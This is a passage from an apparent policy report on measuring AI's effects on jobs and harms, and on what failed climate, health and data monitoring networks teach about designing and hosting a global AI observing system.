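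They also declined to draw a conclusion about AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In Verizon's data, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. But most records did not give the firm's size, and none of the sources separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

Abraham and colleagues went further with deepfakes. As a stand-in for exposure, they used the stars that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and they adjusted for public interest with Google search data. They found that incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed higher. But stars show only that programmers liked a tool. They don't measure how many fake videos people made with it, or whether one scammer used it or thousands did, so abstaining seems the better choice for this kind of harm.

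A survey could supply some of the missing data. A statistical office could ask a random sample of adults whether they had seen an investment advert with a faked celebrity in the past year, whether they had lost money to one, and whether they had complained. The answers would measure exposure and harm in the same people, and would show what share of victims complained, which is the reporting rate. But respondents can't mention fakes they didn't recognise, so the office would also need platforms' counts of the scam adverts they had removed and how many people had seen them.

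Outside crime, Mengesha and colleagues also could not classify wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, because nobody systematically counts searches by state and local police. A law requiring each force to publish its annual number of searches would provide this measure of use. Finding the wrongful arrests that never reached a court or a newspaper would be harder.

### A world without the cause

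Even an accurate harm rate would not show how much harm AI caused, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. Some people who received a bad response from a chatbot would have hurt themselves anyway, and good responses may have prevented some deaths. Robotaxis replace some human drivers, who would also have had crashes.

Climate scientists make this comparison by simulating the past many times with all the known influences on the climate, and again with only natural ones, such as volcanoes and the sun. *Detection* means showing that the observed change is larger than natural variation would produce. To attribute the change to a particular cause, they check, among other things, which set of simulations matches the observations. They can study a single heatwave in the same way. If a heatwave like it occurs once in 50 years in the simulations with human emissions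 and once in 500 years in those without, emissions have made it ten times as likely.

This works because the same physics applies in both worlds. Nobody has an equally reliable model of a labour market or a school system, so researchers look for real people whom AI has not reached or has reached later.

When organisations adopt AI at different times, researchers can compare early adopters with later ones, a method known as *staggered adoption*. Suppose one group of hospitals introduces AI triage this year and another next year. If waiting times fall this year by 12 minutes in the first group and by 5 minutes in the second, the estimated effect of AI is a 7-minute reduction. But the early hospitals may also have had more energetic managers, who could account for some of the difference. Researchers can also use *comparison groups*, such as occupations in which AI can do little of the work,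 although these will differ in other ways too.

*Randomised access* avoids that problem because a lottery decides who gets the AI, as in the experiments on students. But the results can be misleading when people compete. If jobseekers with an AI assistant get jobs that would otherwise have gone to those without one, a trial would find a benefit even though total employment had not changed.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

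*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), is the best-known comparison of occupations. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, for firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together have 3.5 to 5 million employees. It divides occupations into five groups by "exposure", which here means how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up, not how much anyone uses AI.

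Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

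Some details are consistent with AI being a cause. Firms hired fewer young people rather than losing more of them, and the declines were largest in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Leaving out technology firms, or allowing for interest rates and remote work, made little difference.

In a version of the sample going back to 2018, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. It isn't clear which figure is better. Graduates may have done worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the adjustment is right. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

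The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers. For 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data and 2 points in a large national survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and say they do not estimate a causal effect.

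The most serious challenge comes from *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026), which applies today's exposure ranking to periods before generative AI existed. It uses official US data on employment by industry to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. The table gives changes in log employment, which approximate percentage changes when small (−0.10 is a fall of about 10%).

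| Group | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | 0.062 | −0.090 | 0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | 0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | 0.069 |
| Extra gap for the young | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The last row shows the gap between exposed and other industries among young workers, minus the same gap among older workers. This difference was slightly smaller in the 2001 period than after 2022, and slightly larger in the 2008–09 period. Generative AI could not have caused it in either earlier period. Employers in exposed industries evidently cut back on young recruits in those downturns for other reasons, some of which may have applied again after 2022.

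This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because the earlier gaps came with recessions and there was no recession between 2022 and 2025. Meng and Chen also examined 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2007–09 recession, and nearly all had gaps between −0.084 and 0.083. The recent gap is well outside that range, so it needs some explanation. But when they shuffled the exposure ratings at random among industries within the same broad sector, about 12% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large. So something else that affects whole sectors, such as higher interest rates, could still be responsible.

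Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data set for measuring the gap nationally would be complete records of American employment, updated monthly with each worker's age and occupation. Identifying the cause would also require knowing when each firm adopted AI and for what. They could not add this information to their data because ADP had anonymised the firms. Meng and Chen summarise two conflicting results from research that studied adoption directly. Junior hiring slowed in American firms that adopted AI, but in Denmark adoption brought no particular decline for young workers.

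The US Census Bureau already asks firms whether they use AI. If it linked their answers to employment records, researchers could check whether each firm's hiring of young people slowed only after it adopted AI. But firms that expect a bad year might adopt AI and stop hiring at the same time, so a lottery would give more convincing evidence. A government planning to subsidise AI tools for small firms could give the tools to a random half two years before the rest and track whom both halves hired. In at least part of the country, it would have to select whole towns or regions instead of individual firms, because firms with AI may take customers, and therefore jobs, from those still waiting.

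## Where international monitoring networks have failed

Separating AI's effects from those of other causes takes years of consistent records, which many international networks have failed to keep. Some never covered the places that mattered, and others declined once the initial enthusiasm or first grant ran out. A few measured well, but governments ignored the results or punished the country that reported them. These failures need different remedies, because more instruments won't help a country that already measures well but is punished for reporting what it finds.

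### Places and species that few people record

The World Meteorological Organization's Global Basic Observing Network is a set of rules on how many weather stations each country should run and how often it should share their readings. In the poorest countries and small island states, only 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the required weather-balloon stations report to standard, according to the *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) from SOFF, the UN fund that helps countries close the gaps. Just seven surface stations report from 39 fragile and conflict-affected states. WMO's *Closing the gaps in the observing network* reports that Germany has more compliant stations than all of Africa.

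The 9% is a share of the stations that should exist. The rest include stations that nobody built, that broke, or that work but don't send their readings abroad. Sometimes the fix is fairly simple. Rwanda went from one compliant station to four by upgrading its equipment and connecting it to the international data system.

Running costs are harder to cover. A balloon station needs a new balloon, and usually a new instrument, for every launch. A SOFF brochure reports that balloon observations in Africa fell by half between 2015 and 2020.

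Averages can make coverage look better than it is. In the year to March 2026, GCOS (2026) received 246 of the 480 monthly reports it expected (51%) from 40 climate stations in 17 Pacific countries and territories. A second GCOS report (2026) gives a higher figure, 81.1%, for its surface network across the South-West Pacific in 2025. But that region includes Australia and New Zealand, so the average is a poor guide to the small islands. The number of countries with stations that sent no reports rose from six to nine in a year.

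Forecasts in other countries suffer too, because weather crosses borders. In experiments by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, extra stations in regions with few data cut forecast errors by more than 30% in Africa and up to 20% in the Pacific islands. The experiments mainly covered forecasts for the very near future, and SOFF's steering committee has asked for more work on forecasts several days ahead.

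AI monitoring would have similar gaps if every country had to pay for its own surveys. Ethiopia, for example, would pay to discover that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic, while the developer and Amharic speakers everywhere would benefit. A worldwide count of incidents would not show the problem, because a country without data adds no incidents to it.

Biodiversity records are plentiful but badly distributed across species and places. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an open database that governments set up in 2001, holds billions of them. In 2017 Troudet and colleagues examined 626 million and found that more than half were of birds, which make up about 1% of described species. The imbalance followed public interest in each group of species more closely than the amount of research on it. Hughes and colleagues found in 2021 that the records covered less than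 7% of the Earth's surface at a resolution of five kilometres.

Wildlife records sent in by volunteers are mostly of birds, though nobody planned it, because people report what they like to watch. Doubling the number of records would therefore mostly add more birds. AI monitoring could easily become biased towards chatbots in the same way, because software that sorts benefit claims doesn't attract the same public interest.

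### Whether a central agency would have helped

The imbalance in biodiversity data has partly institutional causes, according to O'Connor, Bojinski and colleagues (2020) in *Monitoring global changes in biodiversity and climate essential as ecological crisis intensifies*. Climate scientists had GCOS, which the parties to the UN climate treaty recognised in the late 1990s. GCOS asked its main users, mostly climate modellers, what they needed, then published an official list of variables. Ecologists drew up their variables at an expert workshop in 2012 and developed them in journals. The parties to the biodiversity treaty only invited GEO BON, an informal network of experts, to continue the work.

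As a result, O'Connor and colleagues argue, space agencies had no definitive list of biodiversity variables to plan satellites around, and data sat in several portals. The climate list shared 14 variables with the ocean list but none with the biodiversity list, even though climate and biodiversity scientists both need data on land cover. O'Connor and colleagues want a central agency to coordinate biodiversity observations and propose, as a first step, a joint working group with climate experts and a paid secretariat.

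They are probably right about coordination, but GCOS also shows how little an agency can do without money. The chair of the GCOS steering committee remarked in 2024 that the UN climate treaty recognises the programme but does not fund it (GCOS, 2024). A central agency can tell a space agency what to measure, but GCOS could not keep African balloon stations supplied. Living things would also remain harder to measure than temperature, even with a central agency.

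AI has no such agency either. If researchers published an excellent list of variables in a journal, statistical offices and companies would have no particular reason to adopt it.

### What happened when a ship stopped sailing

The El Niño of 1982–83, a warming of the tropical Pacific that disrupts weather around the world, was the strongest of the century up to then. Scientists did not predict it, and they did not detect it until it was nearly at its peak. *The Tropical Atmosphere Ocean Array (TAO) Refresh* (Bouchard, Bernard and colleagues, 2014) describes the response. Institutions from the United States, Japan, France, Taiwan and Korea took ten years to build an array of about 70 moored buoys across the Pacific, finishing in 1994. From 1996 a dedicated ship, the *Ka'imimoana*, serviced the eastern part. The United States later ran 55 buoys there, and Japan took over the west.

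Such buoys need a visit about once a year because their batteries run down and fishermen, drawn by the fish that gather under them, damage the moorings. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) took the ship out of service in June 2012 and formally decommissioned it two years later. Later in 2012, 20 of the 55 buoys were not working and daily data return was down to 55%, according to NOAA. Michael McPhaden, who had led the project, said that the annual budget for maintenance and upgrades fell from about $10 million in 2012 to $2–3 million in 2013, according to Route Fifty's *Forecast warms for El Niño monitoring system* (2014). Data availability reached its lowest point, 28%, in March 2014.

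Moving a network from research grants to permanent "operational" funding, as climate agencies often recommend, is evidently not enough if another department can still cut a service the network depends on. NOAA had already made this move with the buoys. The US Congress had authorised long-term support in 1997, and between 2005 and 2007 NOAA moved the array from a research laboratory to its operational buoy centre, but neither step guaranteed the ship's budget.

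GCOS, GOOS and WCRP's *Tropical Pacific Observing System, 2020 Workshop* (2014) also reports that only two agencies, NOAA and its Japanese partner JAMSTEC, supported the buoys, and both were short of ship time. The three main offices involved were not in routine contact. JAMSTEC planned to remove five buoys between 2013 and 2015 and replace them with underwater gliders and similar craft. The GCOS monitoring principles advise running old and new instruments side by side, but JAMSTEC could not promise to do so.

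At the workshop, NOAA promised to restore data return to 80% by the end of 2014. Three repair cruises had raised availability above 50% by the end of July, according to *The Revitalized Tropical Atmosphere-Ocean Array (TAO)*. NOAA's buoy centre also put cameras on some buoys, and evidence from one camera led to action against a fishing captain.

It's hard to say how much the lapse cost, because most El Niño damage would occur even with perfect monitoring, and forecasters still had data from satellites and drifting floats. The Guardian's *Predicting El Niño blindfolded?* quotes a *Nature* editorial that compared savings of "a few million dollars" with tens of billions in El Niño damage. A fair comparison would count only the damage that better forecasts could prevent.

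A similar array in the Indian Ocean collapsed more completely during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before the pandemic, five to eight cruises a year serviced the buoys. Between December 2019 and early 2023 there was only one cruise, and the share of data arriving in real time fell from 87% to 2%. The American buoys in the Pacific got through the same period fairly well because NOAA could charter ships.

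In an AI observing system, the equivalent of the ship might be two engineers who, each time a company changes its model, test the software that sorts conversations. If they left, the system would keep producing figures, whereas a dead buoy stops sending readings, and users might not notice for years that the figures had become wrong.

### An alert service that went quiet

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) began in the late 1990s. Its software scans news reports in several languages for signs of disease, and its analysts decide which ones deserve attention. They picked up early reports of the SARS outbreak in China in 2002. GPHIN sent alerts about serious events to subscribers around the world, including the World Health Organization (WHO).

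Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network stopped issuing alerts in May 2019. *The Globe and Mail* reported in 2020 that managers had begun requiring senior approval for alerts and had moved analysts to other work after several quiet years. Canada's Auditor General found in 2021 that the network had issued no alert about the new coronavirus, though its analysts had noticed the outbreak by 31 December 2019 and included it in a daily report for Canadian officials. The alerts resumed in August 2020.

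GPHIN's silence may not have caused much delay. WHO learned of the outbreak on the same day from other sources, and an independent review found no sign that GPHIN could have detected it sooner. But fewer other sources might have reported a different outbreak. AI monitoring would face the same risk after a few years without a major accident, when cutting the analysts who read incident reports started to look like an easy way to save money.

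### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Several networks ran into trouble in 2025 and 2026, often because they depended on the United States. In May 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced that it would dismantle most of the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a network of more than 900 sensors that cost $386 million to build. Hammerschlag's *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation's coastlines* (2026) reported that a ship would collect the first buoy off Oregon in June. The foundation reversed its decision after a public outcry, according to Eos' *Changes in funding could tank quality of ocean heat content data*. The Ocean Observatories Initiative's *OOI Community Status Update* (2026) explains that the network had already been running on an adjusted plan to stay within its funding.

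Public outcry can protect only the instruments that people have heard of, and much of the current risk is to less visible parts of the climate observing system. Dwyer, McGovern and colleagues report in *Global Climate Observation Systems* that measurements of the Earth's energy balance depend on one satellite that has outlived its planned life, and that the calibration of greenhouse-gas instruments relies on one American laboratory. About half of the tropical ocean moorings have disappeared in recent years, so the 2014 rescue did not secure them for long.

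In UNFCCC's *Earth Information Day 2025* (2026), the chair of GCOS warned that it would not continue beyond 2027 without new money. The sums are small, with Dwyer and colleagues giving options from 200,000 to 1 million Swiss francs a year for bare survival and from 3.5 to 5 million for a return to full strength. Its parent organisation, the WMO, is also short of money. Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems* reports staff cuts, a 2026 budget gap that voluntary contributions helped to close, and an uncertain 2027. Dialogue Earth reports that researchers in Britain and elsewhere in Europe also see pressure on their funding.

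Health networks were also vulnerable because they depended on a single funder. In March 2025, WHO warned that its network of more than 700 measles and rubella laboratories, funded solely by the United States, faced imminent shutdown. The US withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. In early 2025, the US government also ended the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had collected comparable household data in about 90 countries since the 1980s. Private donors later paid to finish some of the surveys, but interviews missed in a given year cannot be conducted retroactively.

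These surveys are a close model for the AI monitoring needed in countries without a strong statistical office. If a single government or foundation funded an AI version, an election or a change of strategy could end it in every country at once.

### Travel bans for the country that reported Omicron

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. South Africa's laboratories routinely sequenced coronavirus samples, and on 24 November 2021 the country reported a new variant, soon named Omicron. The next day Britain announced restrictions on travel from six southern African countries, most of which had not yet confirmed a case of the variant. The United States then restricted travel from eight countries in the region.

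South Africa's foreign ministry called the Omicron travel bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch health officials then found the variant in a sample taken in the Netherlands on 19 November, five days before South Africa's report. The bans applied to countries near the laboratory that had identified the variant, even though it had already spread to Europe.

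Governments had some reason to be cautious. In the first days nobody knew how severe Omicron was, and a short delay could have allowed more people to get booster vaccinations. But the next country to find a variant will remember what happened to South Africa. The regulations require a government that blocks travel to give WHO its scientific reasons, but WHO cannot penalise a government that ignores its advice.

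Better detection makes a country look more dangerous even when it isn't. Suppose ten new variants arise in each of two countries. One has good laboratories and finds five, while the other finds one. A foreign government that bans travel after each discovery will impose five bans on the first country and one on the second. The first country could face fewer bans by sequencing fewer samples.

AI companies already have a similar incentive not to look for problems or report them. OpenAI's disclosure about users with suicidal thoughts sharply raised the harm recorded in the AI Incident Database, whereas a chatbot maker that never checked for such users would have added nothing. Honest reporting will become rarer if regulators and journalists treat the number of problems a company reports as a measure of how dangerous its product is.

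The health regulations do let WHO act on information from sources other than governments, such as news reports and doctors, and ask the government concerned to verify it. A country that hides an outbreak therefore risks exposure. An AI monitor could use complaints from users in the same way, as long as it also made sure that a company would be worse off concealing a problem than reporting it promptly.

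### A database with one gatekeeper

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird-flu samples with WHO, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. GISAID, a database of virus sequences that opened in 2008, encouraged countries to share data by requiring users to identify themselves and credit the laboratories that supplied it, and by forbidding them to pass it on. Partly because of these strict rules, laboratories had contributed about 15 million coronavirus sequences by early 2023.

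The same rules gave one organisation power over who could study the pandemic. In March 2023 an international group found that Chinese researchers had uploaded to GISAID sequences from swabs taken at the Huanan market in Wuhan in early 2020. Some swabs that tested positive for the virus also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. After the group contacted the Chinese researchers, the data were no longer visible in GISAID.

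When the group published its analysis, GISAID temporarily suspended the group members' access. It said they had broken its terms by publishing while the Chinese team's own paper was under review. The group denied doing anything wrong. *Science* reported the following month that other researchers had also lost access, sometimes without understanding why, and that outsiders found it hard to learn how GISAID was governed.

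Making everything public might have prevented this dispute, but it could also have reduced the supply of data, since some countries had joined because of the restrictions. Letting researchers appeal to someone outside the organisation, publishing the reasons for each suspension and keeping a second copy of the data elsewhere would have protected researchers with less risk of reducing the supply.

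AI usage data will probably need a gatekeeper too, to protect privacy. The same trouble could follow if the body holding the data also decided alone who could use them. It would be worse if a company could withdraw a data set after someone found an embarrassing result in it.

### Rankings that the World Bank's staff altered

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The ranking became influential because governments advertised their positions and some reformed their laws to move up. This gave governments strong reasons to lobby over the ranking. As with any measure that becomes a target, they also had reason to improve their scores without improving what the scores were meant to measure.

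In 2020, staff internally reported irregularities in the data, and the Bank paused the report. Its review found that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. In the 2020 edition, Azerbaijan should have ranked 28th instead of 34th, and Saudi Arabia 63rd instead of 62nd. The Bank ended the report in September 2021.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank and concluded that staff had changed China's data under pressure from senior leaders while the Bank was seeking more capital from its members, including China. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the account of her role. The board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show improper conduct.

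Whoever was responsible, the Bank had a conflict of interest from the beginning because it ranked the governments that owned and financed it. Many small scoring decisions could move a country several places, and an outsider who saw only the final table could not have spotted the changes.

An AI monitoring body would be in the same position if it ranked companies that paid its membership fees or could cut off its data. It could protect itself by fixing the scoring rules before any data arrived, publicly logging every later correction, and releasing enough data for others to recompute the results. The Bank's successor report, *Business Ready*, publishes much more of its underlying data. Leaving out an overall ranking would also help.

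### Undeclared emissions that showed up in the air

CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to report their CFC-11 production every year and to end it by 2010. By then, reported production was close to zero.

Scientists also measured the gas directly in air samples from remote sites. Its concentration should have kept falling at a predictable pace, because old foam and equipment release less each year and sunlight slowly breaks the gas down in the upper atmosphere. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%.

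Air measurements can reveal emissions that nobody declared, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and destroys 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, sources on the ground must have released 50,000 tonnes. If it later falls by only 37,000 tonnes in a year, releases must have risen to about 63,000. Montzka and colleagues also had to allow for changes in air circulation, which can slow the decline without any new emissions.

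The global figure did not show who was responsible. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal production, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their 2008 to 2012 level.

Independent measurement and the response to it both succeeded here, but there were gaps. About five years passed between the start of the increase and its publication. Rigby and colleagues could locate much of the increase because two stations happened to be downwind of eastern China, but large parts of the world have no station close enough to locate such an increase. The source of the rest remains uncertain.

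AI monitoring could fail in the same way if it relied on companies' own figures without independent measurements. Independent checks on AI would be less precise than those on CFC-11, which has no natural source and breaks down at a known rate. For instance, a regulator could compare the number of tokens a company says it processed with the electricity its data centres used. If they used enough electricity to process three times as many tokens, the company might have understated its use, but it might also have been training a new model or running inefficient chips. An auditor could use the comparison to decide what to investigate. Records from hospitals, courts and consumer agencies could provide a similar check on harm, since AI companies don't write them.

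### Warnings that arrived in time

Monitoring does not guarantee a response. The United States set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network in 1985, after famine in Ethiopia. From late 2010, the network and a UN partner repeatedly warned of a severe food crisis in Somalia, but most of the aid money came only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. A later study for the two organisations estimated that about 258,000 people died.

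More rain gauges or market surveys would hardly have changed that outcome. Donors had the warnings, but many waited for certainty, and the armed group al-Shabaab and American anti-terrorism rules obstructed aid. Some relief agencies now agree in advance on a forecast threshold that releases money automatically, so officials don't have to argue about each warning.

The same famine network later failed in the opposite way. It went offline in January 2025, when the US government froze foreign aid, and was only partly restored by the middle of the year. During those months, even donors who wanted to act early would have had less information to guide them.

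An AI monitoring system should record failures to collect data separately from failures to act on it. If hiring software had rejected older applicants for three years, investigators would need to know whether nobody had counted the rejections or whether a regulator had received the figures and done nothing. The table uses "measurement" for cases where data were missing or wrong, "access" where people who needed the data could not get them, and "response" where people had sound data but ignored or misused them.

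| Cause | Example | What failed | Warning sign | Safeguard for AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Weather stations in poor countries; records dominated by birds | Measurement | World totals that don't list the countries and uses with no data | Pooled money for surveys where data are thinnest; a published map of gaps |
| Lapsed upkeep | Pacific buoys | Measurement | Falling data return; one ship, laboratory or funder | Several funders; a protected maintenance budget; spare capacity |
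| Neglect in quiet years | GPHIN | Access | Fewer alerts while the number of events stays the same | Analysts who can issue alerts without senior approval; regular drills |
| Punished honesty | Omicron travel bans | Response | Reports drop after a reporter suffers for one | Lighter treatment for prompt reports; other sources that expose silence |
| Control by a gatekeeper | GISAID | Access | Unexplained suspensions; data that disappear | Outside appeals; published access rules; a second copy of the data |
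| Manipulated figures | *Doing Business* | Measurement | Late changes that favour a funder or member | Scoring rules fixed in advance; a public log of corrections; no overall ranking |
| Unchecked self-reports | CFC-11 | Measurement by governments; independent air sampling worked | Declared totals that don't fit outside evidence | Regular comparison with electricity, court, hospital and survey data |
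| No reaction to a warning | Somalia in 2011 | Response | Repeated warnings with no decision on record | Thresholds agreed in advance; a named office that must reply publicly |

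## Which institutions could run it, who would pay and why anyone would report

Most safeguards against these failures, including protected budgets and outside appeals, need an organisation to run them. In climate monitoring, several organisations share the work. National weather services and space agencies *observe*, following standards they agree on through the WMO and GCOS. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which takes no measurements, *assesses* what the published research supports. Governments then *decide* what to do, mainly by negotiating under the UN climate treaty.

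This separation protects the measurements. A government that dislikes a sentence in an IPCC summary can argue for milder wording, but it can't change the temperature that a station in another country recorded. *Doing Business* had no such protection, because the World Bank compiled the scores while negotiating with the countries it was scoring.

AI already has assessment bodies and forums where governments talk, but no observing system to supply them with data.

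### A panel that can only review other people's data

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Its mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain. It reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all UN member states. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that neither body makes or enforces rules, and it calls the panel an "early-warning system". That description seems optimistic, because the panel has no surveys or instruments of its own and can warn only of things that others have already measured and written up.

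A separate group does similar work for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel.

The UN panel's July 2026 report lists questions the panel could not answer. The panel could not say with confidence whether the time AI saves on individual tasks leads to economy-wide growth, or how AI will affect jobs. It found no standardised measurement of AI's environmental effects across the full life cycle. On culture and autonomy, it had "snapshots" such as engagement figures and case studies, but no record of how effects build up over time. Reading more papers would not fill most of these gaps, because nobody has collected the data.

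The UN's AI panel works much faster than the IPCC, its climate counterpart. Its members first met on 3 March and published on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and the equivalent body on biodiversity takes three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Those bodies are slow partly because outsiders review several drafts and governments approve the summaries. The AI panel's findings need no approval from the UN, and its short thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

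A yearly cycle is probably right for AI, because agents can go from a small share of use to most of it within a year. According to the web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the next annual report will inform the Dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027. But a report published in 2027 will still be out of date if the newest comparable figures on countries describe 2023, and the panel can do little to fix that.

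### Disputes over the panel's independence

Governments disagreed about how closely to supervise the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the bloc wanted governments to have some administrative link to the panel and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments that help choose the questions are more likely to use the answers, but they may also try to soften them.

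There was wide agreement on keeping technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Excluding them would have removed people who know how the systems work. They can't outvote the other 36 members, but they could influence which topics get attention. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests.

Governments also wanted to limit the influence of the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat. The head of that office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies. The resolution that created the panel left out how the panel should write its rules of procedure.

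The panel's July report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, but a body that collected the companies' data would face suspicion of donor influence more often, because it would decide every month which figures to accept.

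### What became of the Global AI Observatory

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, came close to describing an observing system. It proposed a body with six functions. The table compares these functions with what existed in December 2026.

| Proposed function | Does it exist? |
|---|---|
| A standardised global database of incidents | Partly: several public databases and an OECD reporting format, but no common global record |
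| A registry of the AI systems with the largest effects | Only in some countries |
| Shared data on AI spending, location, uses and applications | Partly: research institutes and the OECD publish a good deal on investment, but data on use are thin |
| Working groups that gather data on jobs, education, media and health | Partly: the UN panel reviews research on these subjects but doesn't gather data |
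| Model laws and policy options for governments | Partly: international organisations offer advice, but the UN panel may not prescribe policy |
| An annual report and a global debate about it | Yes: the UN panel's report and the Global Dialogue |

The one function that fully exists needs only experts, meetings and published papers, while most of the incomplete ones need a company or government to hand over information it would rather keep private.

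The proposal may have contributed to this by taking the IPCC as its model. Mulgan and colleagues wanted a faster and more flexible IPCC, but running an incident database and a registry is observational work, for which the WMO would have been the closer precedent. They also warned that the greatest risk was many unconnected efforts, none with enough support to succeed, and that is roughly what happened over the next three years.

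### Five possible hosts

An existing organisation or a new one could run an observing system for AI. The ratings in this table are judgements, and the acceptability ratings could change after an election.

| Host | Members | Legal powers | Skill | Speed | Acceptable to the US and China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel or a UN agency | Nearly every country | None over companies | Reviewing research | Annual reports | China probably; the US probably not |
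| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries, including the US but not China | Can bind its members, but has relied on recommendations for AI | Statistics, incident formats | Moderate | The US probably; China not as the only host |
| UN Statistical Commission | 24 elected states; other countries' statisticians also attend | Sets standards; national offices can compel answers at home | Surveys, confidentiality | Slow | China probably; the US uncertain |
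| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the US and Kenya but not China | None as a network | Testing AI models | Fast | The US probably; China is outside |
| New body | Whoever joins | Whatever its treaty provides | Has to recruit | Slow to start | Depends on who proposes it |

The UN Statistical Commission is the least discussed of these institutions, but it has a strong claim to run the system. It brings together the heads of national statistical offices, which already survey firms and workers. Its principles require offices to keep individual records confidential and use them only for statistics, and usage data would need the same rule. But the commission is slow. It adopted a new version of the national accounts, the standard behind figures such as GDP, in 2025, and the previous version dated from 2008. It also has little experience with AI systems, and the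 UN department that provides its staff is one of dozens of bodies that the United States said in January 2026 it would leave.

Members of the network of AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, can examine a model within days of its release. But they mostly test AI before or just after release, and few have ever run a household survey.

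A new body would avoid these inherited limits but take longer to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. That was quick for a treaty organisation, but at the same pace a body proposed now would not start until 2030. China has already helped to found a new organisation. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that this body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, opened in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. The United States is unlikely to send it data.

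No single institution would do all the observing work well, so it would be sensible to divide it. Statistical offices could run the surveys, the OECD could maintain the incident format, and the AI institutes could check how companies classify conversations. A small joint secretariat would keep the definitions consistent. The Global Climate Observing System works roughly like this, with four sponsoring organisations, and its funding problems show the risk that each sponsor will assume another will pay.

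Any host would also depend on people in each country who can investigate incidents. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) cites a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

### How countries came to share weather data

Weather services share data because they can't work without one another's. A forecaster in Paris needs readings from the Atlantic and North America to predict next week's weather. The United States and the Soviet Union needed each other's observations enough to exchange them during the Cold War. The World Weather Watch, which began in 1963, had main centres in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne.

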